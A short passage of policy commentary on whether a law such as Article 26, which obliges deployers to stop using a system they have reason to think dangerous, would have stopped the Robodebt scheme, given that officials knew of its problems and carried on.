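Even a law that covered such software might not have stopped Robodebt, because officials already knew about the problem and carried on. Article 26 is the only one of the four that requires deployers to stop using a system once they have reason to think it dangerous. It leaves that judgement first to the deployer, which for Robodebt was a government counting on the savings.
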